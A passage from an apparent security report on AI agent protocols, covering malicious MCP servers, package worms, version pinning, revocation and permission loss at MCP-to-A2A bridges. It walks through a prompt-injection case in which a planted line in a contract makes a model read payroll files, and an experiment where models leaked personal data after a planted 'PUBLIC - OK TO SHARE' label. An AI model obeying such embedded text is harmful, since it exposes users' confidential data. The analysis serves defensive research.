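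The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and treated those as 300 organizations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day in total. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. If both counts are right, nearly all the downloads came in a single week. Some may also have been of the earlier, harmless versions, so far fewer emails may have been stolen than Koi estimated.

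The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding email until their owners removed them. According to ThaiCERT, the bad version came out on 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, appeared nine days later.

### A package worm reaches MCP

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that spread through package repositories. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals the developer's credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, which spread the worm to others who install them. Geer and colleagues feared this kind of cascade in 2003, but through a shared operating system rather than shared packages.

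Several of the 2026 outbreaks involved MCP. In February a worm in at least 19 npm packages added malicious MCP servers to the settings of AI assistants on infected machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. The worm also collected keys for nine language model providers. Raj (2026) notes in *SANDWORM_MODE* that the packages imitated the names of popular packages such as claude-code. The worm was already running on a machine when it added the MCP servers, which gave it another way to misuse the assistant.

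The May outbreak infected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) describes how the malware obtained valid publishing tokens, so the infected versions appeared to come from the real publishers. Zorz's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that another variant attacked MCP-themed packages on PyPI in June.

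A larger outbreak began on 4 August, after attackers took over the account of a developer who maintains the storage library keyv. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* reports that the worm spread from 11 packages to about 440, with more than 2,200 malicious versions. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) analyzes the worm.

The official MCP Registry linked to a project infected with the worm. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) then reported that the worm had arrived "directly through" the registry, which overstates the evidence, because nobody had broken into the registry or changed the package it listed. The link was in the entry for a cryptocurrency tool called V.A.P.E., which pointed to a package on PyPI and to the tool's source code on GitHub. The package was clean, so people who only installed the server weren't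 infected. The malware was in settings files alongside the source code, and it ran when a developer opened that folder in Claude Code or the editor Visual Studio Code.

### Installing without any catalogue

Many users follow a guide instead of consulting a catalogue. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73%, or about 93, told users to run code straight from a GitHub address without an integrity check, which compares the download with a fingerprint of the file the publisher intended to release. They don't explain how they chose the guides when they report this figure, so it may not hold for guides in general. It also doesn't show how many users came to harm.

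Criminals have exploited this habit. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and stole from the people who ran them. The security company Apiiro found 36 of the operation's repositories still online, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). Apiiro also traced about $49,900 in payments since February to the attackers' wallets, although some of that money may have come from people infected in other ways.

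The malware ran as soon as the host started the server, before the agent called any tool, so the confirmation prompt that MCP recommends for tool calls came too late to stop it.

Catalogues can also lead users to servers that have changed owners. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by a researcher at OX, reports that six of the addresses OX checked, or only about one in 850, were on expired domains that anyone, including an attacker, could register for $4 to $12 a year. The article also claims that MCP marketplaces don't vet servers at all. That claim is too broad if UpGuard is right that GitHub's catalogue accepts only official servers.

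### What pinning and signing can prevent

Users can protect themselves from a bad update by pinning a server, which means telling the host to run one exact version. Someone who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would never have received the line that copied emails. Registry entries for one type of package must include a fingerprint of the file. The registry doesn't check the fingerprint, but Model Context Protocol states that clients check it before installation. This would reveal a file swapped after publication.

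Pinning a server's version can still leave the packages it depends on, usually dozens, free to change. Zorz describes a test by the network security company Corelight in which one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of packages in five weeks. Of the 69 packages involved, 23 changed, including the MCP SDK. The command fixed the server's version but let the launcher choose new versions of its dependencies, so a worm in any of them could have entered without a change to the server's version number. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab, and found a similar problem in the recommended installation method for 23 of them, though the servers weren't a random sample.

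Corelight closed the gap by freezing five servers together with all their packages, and nothing changed over two weeks and 457 starts. But a frozen server also misses security fixes. In one of the five, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. A company that freezes its servers to reduce the risk of a malicious update therefore has to review and update them itself, or it risks running software with old flaws.

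A digital signature shows who published a package and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't help if the publisher is dishonest, as with postmark-mcp, or if someone has stolen the publisher's credentials, as in the 2026 worm outbreaks. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, point out that npm, PyPI and browser extension stores adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after earlier abuse, and recommend similar steps for MCP. The worms spread through npm and PyPI anyway. According to OX Security, GitHub had announced malware scanning for new npm packages a week before the August outbreak. These measures may still have stopped other attacks, but attacks blocked at publication are rarely reported.

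### Withdrawing a bad server

The best argument for a central registry is that its maintainers can warn everyone with a single decision. When the maintainers of the official MCP Registry remove a server, they change its status to "deleted", and catalogues that copy the registry hourly can then drop it. But each catalogue's operators decide whether to do so, and the entry usually remains readable. Removal also leaves installed copies running, as happened with postmark-mcp. To stop these copies, hosts would have to check a server's status every time they start it.

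Publishers have less power than the maintainers. Model Context Protocol notes that publishers currently can't delete their own entries. Coding agents can also bring abandoned servers back into use. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents install deprecated servers they know from their training data, including some with serious flaws.

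Trust can be organized without central control. Maloyan and Namiot considered three designs for the authorities that would issue AttestMCP's certificates, and the same choice arises for registries.

| Design | Who vouches for servers | Reach if an attacker controls one authority | Speed of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One organization | Every user | Fast, since one organization decides |
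| Federated | Several organizations that may accept each other's certificates | Every user whose host accepts that authority | Fast only if the organizations share a list and act on it |
| Web of trust | Individuals who vouch for one another | People who trust that individual, directly or through others | Slow and uneven, since each user must learn of the problem |

Maloyan and Namiot chose the federated design, in which companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains recognize each other's certificates. This avoids dependence on one company, but it may not limit the damage from a break-in. If every host accepts certificates from every member, an attacker who breaks into the weakest member can reach every host. Similarly, an agent that supports four protocols is exposed to flaws in any of them. A federation limits the damage only if each member can certify just a restricted set of servers,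 or if hosts accept certificates from only some members.

The proposal sets a target of four hours for emergency revocations and 24 hours for others, and hosts would refresh their information hourly, so an emergency decision could take about five hours to reach every host. Nobody has tested whether volunteers and competing companies could meet these targets. The central repository npm has a mixed record. In May it removed Mistral's infected packages after about three hours, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm*, but in August two infected packages stayed up for three days (OX Security).

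Faster revocation also helps little if nobody has noticed the attack. The public record of postmark-mcp's backdoor appeared about nine days after the bad version was released. If the registry had revoked the package 24 hours later, the exposure would have lasted about ten days. Revoking it after four hours instead would have shortened the exposure by only about 8%. Earlier detection would do more than faster revocation against slow thefts like this one, but both matter against a worm that spreads in hours.

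### A shared protocol without a shared distributor

These incidents are poor evidence against a dominant protocol, because most of the damage spread through distributors that aren't specific to MCP. The August worm spread through npm, which mainly stores software unrelated to agents. If four tool protocols were equally popular, developers would probably still publish most of their servers on npm and PyPI, and one worm could infect servers for all four. In the earlier model, a shared repository is a cause of failure common to all the protocols that use it, and adding protocols doesn't remove it.

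A dominant protocol can also have many distributors. Users can get MCP servers from public catalogues, a company's private catalogue or the server's own developer. Distribution is even less centralized in A2A, where each company publishes its own Agent Card, so an attacker has to compromise companies one at a time. But no central body can withdraw a dishonest agent's card from everyone at once.

MCP did contribute to the attacks. Because many assistants accept the same kind of server, the attackers behind the February worm could write one malicious server and add it to several assistants. MCP's popularity also makes it more worthwhile to impersonate a company like Postmark. With several protocols, criminals would have had to prepare more versions or accept fewer victims. But a fake email tool could steal messages under any protocol that lets a stranger's program send email, and the Smithery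 flaw had nothing to do with the rules for MCP's messages.

A company worried about this kind of attack can therefore reduce its exposure without giving up MCP. It can run its own catalogue, pin the servers it approves to fixed versions and assign someone to update them. Moving to a less common protocol while still installing unreviewed packages from npm would leave the company open to the same worm.

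## The security costs of several protocols at once

A company that gives up MCP still has to connect its agents to tools. It could go back to writing its own connectors, or adopt less common protocols and translate between them. Both choices have security risks, which researchers have studied much less than MCP's.

### Private connectors leave few records

Private connectors are still common in online shopping. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how developers had to connect each shopping assistant to each shop separately. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol would replace those connections with one standard, but only 26 sites had adopted it by September 2026.

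No public survey found so far shows how many private connectors have security flaws. The closest evidence comes from the two experiments that compared MCP with direct function calls, and they disagreed about which was safer overall. They also used code written for laboratory tests, which has little in common with a connector that one employee wrote in 2023 and nobody has reviewed since.

Public catalogues of vulnerabilities can't fill the gap, because flaws in MCP are more likely to be found and disclosed than flaws in a company's own connector. Outsiders can't inspect the connector's code, and the company can fix a hole without telling anyone. Anyone can examine an MCP server on GitHub, and people get more attention for finding a flaw in a famous protocol.

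The same bias affects comparisons between published protocols. *MCP vs A2A Attack Surface*, on the personal security site snailsploit, counted more than 30 catalogued vulnerabilities for MCP by March 2026 and none for A2A. By September, Lotfi and colleagues had found 11 flaws in A2A's rules, so the earlier count of zero may mean only that few people had looked.

An example with invented numbers shows how such counts can mislead. The 20 applications and 50 services from the start need either 1,000 private connectors or 70 MCP implementations. If 10% of each have a serious flaw, there are 100 flaws in the private connectors and 7 in the MCP implementations. If 2% of the private flaws and 60% of the MCP flaws become public, the catalogue lists two for the private connectors and about four for MCP, which makes MCP look twice as bad even though it has 93 fewer flaws.

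But the number of exposed connections is a better measure than the number of flaws. Each MCP connection depends on two implementations, one in the application and one in the service, and a flaw in either may expose it. About 190 of the 1,000 connections would then be exposed, compared with 100 for private connectors. MCP would match private connectors if shared testing cut its flaw rate from 10% to about 5%, but nobody knows whether it has.

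### Four protocols under one method

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared MCP and A2A with Agora and ANP, two less common protocols for communication between agents. They assessed 12 weaknesses, of which four concern setting up an agent or tool, four its normal operation and four its updates. They adapted a general risk-assessment method from NIST, the US standards institute. For each weakness, they rated the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do, both on a scale from 1 to 3, and multiplied the two ratings. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high.

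The team had too few deployments to rely on incident data, so it worked from specifications and design documents. For each weakness, it considered whether the protocol required a safeguard, made it optional or omitted it, and how far the damage could spread. The ratings are therefore expert judgments, and some are open to dispute. For example, the paper faults MCP because agents "share the whole context with tools", but MCP's specification limits each server to the context it needs.

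MCP and Agora did worst overall. A2A was in the middle, and ANP did best because it gives every agent a cryptographic identity. None of the four was low-risk on every weakness.

None of the four protocols reliably cancels old credentials after an update, and none forces agents to refuse an outdated version with known flaws. A company that switched from one to another would still have to solve both problems itself.

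Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, they ran 11 security checks on MCP, A2A, ANP and two other protocols, using model-checking software as Lotfi and colleagues did for A2A. Of the 35 failures, 20 came from four checks that all five protocols failed: explicit consent, complete audit records, handling of credentials and safe behaviour after an error. Many of the requirements were the researchers' own, so a failure often means that a protocol lacks a safeguard, not that anyone broke its rules.

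These shared gaps limit how much safety a second protocol can add. Their details differ, so the protocols aren't necessarily equally vulnerable to the same attack, but an attacker who understands a gap in one protocol will know where to look in another.

Other risks mainly affect one protocol. Agents using Agora negotiate in ordinary language and agree on written "protocol documents", so an altered document can spread from agent to agent. Anbiaee and colleagues worry that attackers could flood A2A agents with messages, because the protocol doesn't limit message queues. In ANP, a token for one layer might also work in another.

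The team tested one MCP risk directly by connecting a client to a genuine server and a hostile one that both offered a payment tool with the same name. When the client chose the first match, all 100 payments went to the attacker if the hostile server was listed first, and none did if the genuine server was. When the two descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, the attacker received 52 of 100 payments.

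Those results follow almost directly from the selection rules, since a client that always picks the first tool will pick a hostile one if it comes first. The test doesn't measure how often real hosts choose this way, but it shows that MCP leaves the choice to each host. A host could prevent the mix-up by tying every tool to its server.

### A folder limit that disappears at a bridge

Using several protocols for one task adds a risk that none of them has alone. A bridge between two protocols can translate a request correctly while losing the permission that came with it.

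Suppose a lawyer wants a summary of some contracts and lets her planning agent read one folder and nothing else.

1. The planning agent sends the job to a research agent through A2A. The message's metadata contains the limit "read only /contracts/2026".
2. A bridge in the research agent's software turns the job into MCP calls to the firm's file server.
3. Each call contains the tool's name, read_file, and the location of a file. MCP has no standard field for the lawyer's limit, so the bridge drops it.
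4. The bridge attaches its own access token, which allows it to read the whole drive.
5. One contract contains a planted instruction to read /payroll/salaries too. The model obeys, and the server returns the file because the token is valid.

No program has broken its own protocol's rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that MCP ties a token to a client, a user's consent and a set of permissions on a single server, and that the server carries out a call if the token is valid. The A2A log shows a request about one folder and the MCP log shows an authorized read, so only someone who compared the two logs would notice the problem.

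A careful developer can prevent this. The file server could offer a separate permission for each folder, and the bridge could request a token for only the folder it needs. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that MCP and A2A standardize only broad permissions, so developers have to work out the finer ones themselves. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, the holder of an OAuth token, such as the bridge, also can't reduce the token's permissions without going back to the issuer, and the token doesn't record who delegated the job. None of the identity schemes the proposal reviewed worked across both MCP and A2A.

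Bridges between protocols already exist. *InterSAGE* (2026) lists IBM's ContextForge, a gateway that handles MCP, A2A and ordinary web services. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) recommends that such gateways preserve the sender's authority along with the task, but developers don't have to follow this recommendation. Acharya and Gupta list confusion between protocols as a type of attack, but none of the three MCP benchmarks they examined tests for it.

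### Whether different protocols make the loss worse

Zheng and colleagues also modelled eight combinations of protocols and checked 43 security requirements where the protocols connect, of which 30 failed. In the combination of MCP and A2A, hostile text from an MCP tool could reach the bridge between them and give an agent more authority than anyone had granted it, without a complete record of how this happened.

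Two of the eight combinations joined a protocol to itself. The table separates them from the mixed pairs, using the paper's counts.

| Combination | Requirements checked | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP with MCP | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| A2A with A2A | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| MCP with A2A | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| Five other mixed pairs | 23 | 16 (70%) |

Mixed-protocol pairs failed 72% of their requirements, and same-protocol pairs failed 64%. The researchers didn't check the same requirements for every pair, and 11 checks on same-protocol pairs are too few for the gap to mean much. Still, the results suggest that most of the danger comes from passing content and authority between programs and that mixing protocols adds less, so most of the danger would remain under a single dominant protocol.

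The models were small, with at most 12 operations, and used protocol versions that predate A2A 1.0 and MCP's July 2026 revision. The team reproduced some failures in working software that bridged MCP with MCP and MCP with a protocol for code editors, but it tested the combination of MCP and A2A only in a model. The percentages therefore can't show how many real bridges are unsafe.

Different protocols do change who can fix the problem. The maintainers of MCP can correct a loss between two MCP servers by adding a field and a test. To correct a loss between MCP and A2A, the maintainers of both protocols have to agree on a format, and then somebody has to update the bridge. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for security at a bridge.

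Limits can also be lost inside A2A, as with the payment agent whose identity is lost in a chain. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) added protection to an A2A chain that handles medical claims. The protection rejected 14 of 15 attacks but missed one that added a permission halfway along the chain. In a separate test, they gave the hospital's agent the key that all the agents shared for protecting authorizations. The agent raised a claim from €120 to €9,000, and every check accepted the result. Even protection designed for the chain can fail if an intermediary can rewrite the original permission.

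*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested real models on a task that crosses the two protocols. Each model read a made-up customer record through MCP and then decided whether to send a message to an outside agent through A2A. The record was labelled confidential, labelled "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" or left unlabelled, and the personal details were always the same. Each model had 40 trials in each of these three conditions.

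With the public label, Claude Sonnet 5 copied personal details into its message in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 5 with no label and 1 with a confidential label. Three versions of GPT-5.6 copied them in 10, 5 and 0 trials with the public label and never without it. So some models treat a line of text inside a record as permission to share the record. An attacker who can edit the record could add that line, and neither protocol would help the outside agent or the user tell who wrote it.

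The experiment used ten invented scenarios and counted only exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrases. It also did not test messages that stayed within one protocol. The models might have trusted the label just as much if they had sent the record through a second MCP tool.

### Identity across company boundaries

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, addressed fragmented identity in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The paper considers existing methods adequate when an agent uses several tools inside one company, where a single system can identify everyone and manage their consent. It says these methods break down when agents work across companies or keep working after the user has left. The paper calls communication between different identity systems an "interoperability nightmare", and says the difficulties multiply when agents create other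 agents and each needs narrower permissions than the last.

This puts the main boundary between organizations rather than protocols. Two companies that both use A2A may still identify users and define permissions differently, while a company that runs both MCP and A2A under a single identity system could avoid much of the confusion. A shared way to express identity and limits might therefore improve safety more than a shared message format, and every protocol could adopt it.

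### Two ways to record a buyer's consent

Payments are a current example of an area with several standards, and a lost permission there can cost money. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol later that month.

AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol recorded consent differently at launch. With AP2, the buyer signed a digital statement called a mandate, either to approve one exact shopping cart or to set conditions for a later purchase. The merchant and payment companies could check the signature. With the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the buyer confirmed the purchase on a checkout screen in the assistant, and the merchant received a payment token that worked only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. The token limited what the agent could spend, but the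 company that ran the assistant held most of the evidence of what the buyer saw and approved.

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to spend at most $100 on running shoes, and only if the shop accepts returns. An AP2 mandate could include both conditions. If a bridge converted it into the other protocol's token, the $100 limit would carry over, but the token would have no obvious place for the returns condition, which could be lost just as the lawyer's folder limit was.

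The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, reports that version 0.2 of AP2 lets agents buy things on their own, following instructions the buyer approved in advance. The buyer then sees no final screen where they might notice a missing condition, so such an omission matters more.

The two protocols have moved closer in governance but have not merged. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, the FIDO Alliance announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated AP2 and Mastercard had contributed its own framework for verifying a buyer's intent. People from Mastercard and Visa lead the alliance's payments group, and OpenAI helps lead a separate group on how users delegate actions to agents. But the alliance names only Google's and Mastercard's contributions, not the protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, as the starting point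 for its payment rules.

Companies seem to be preparing for several standards to survive. In October, PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warned merchants not to wait for a winning standard, because there probably won't be one. A month earlier, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) described an effort to connect the three companies' systems. This would spare merchants some work, but the connections will need to preserve every limit a buyer sets. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open standards* (2026) that nobody had yet settled how to confirm who is behind an agent's purchase.

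### What several protocols offer in return

The best-supported benefit of having several protocols is a fallback, such as HTTP/1.1 during the Rapid Reset attacks. To have one, an agent would need a second working connection to the same tools, with equally strict permissions. If the second connection's permissions are looser, it becomes a target for attackers. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that combining protocols with different checks may allow downgrade attacks, in which an attacker forces a connection to use weaker protection.

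If agents are split among several protocols, a flaw in one should affect fewer of them, because each protocol has fewer users. Older examples like Heartbleed, a bug in one TLS library, support having several SDKs more than several protocols. There is no known incident in which users of a rival agent protocol escaped a flaw that affected everyone else. The benefit would also shrink if many agents supported every protocol.

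The argument that competition improves security has the weakest evidence. Rival designs produce useful ideas, such as ANP's cryptographic identities. But developers still favoured A2A, and their preference fits Thaler and Aboba's account of how protocols succeed at first. Customers would have to start choosing protocols for their security before competition could put much pressure on maintainers to fix faults.
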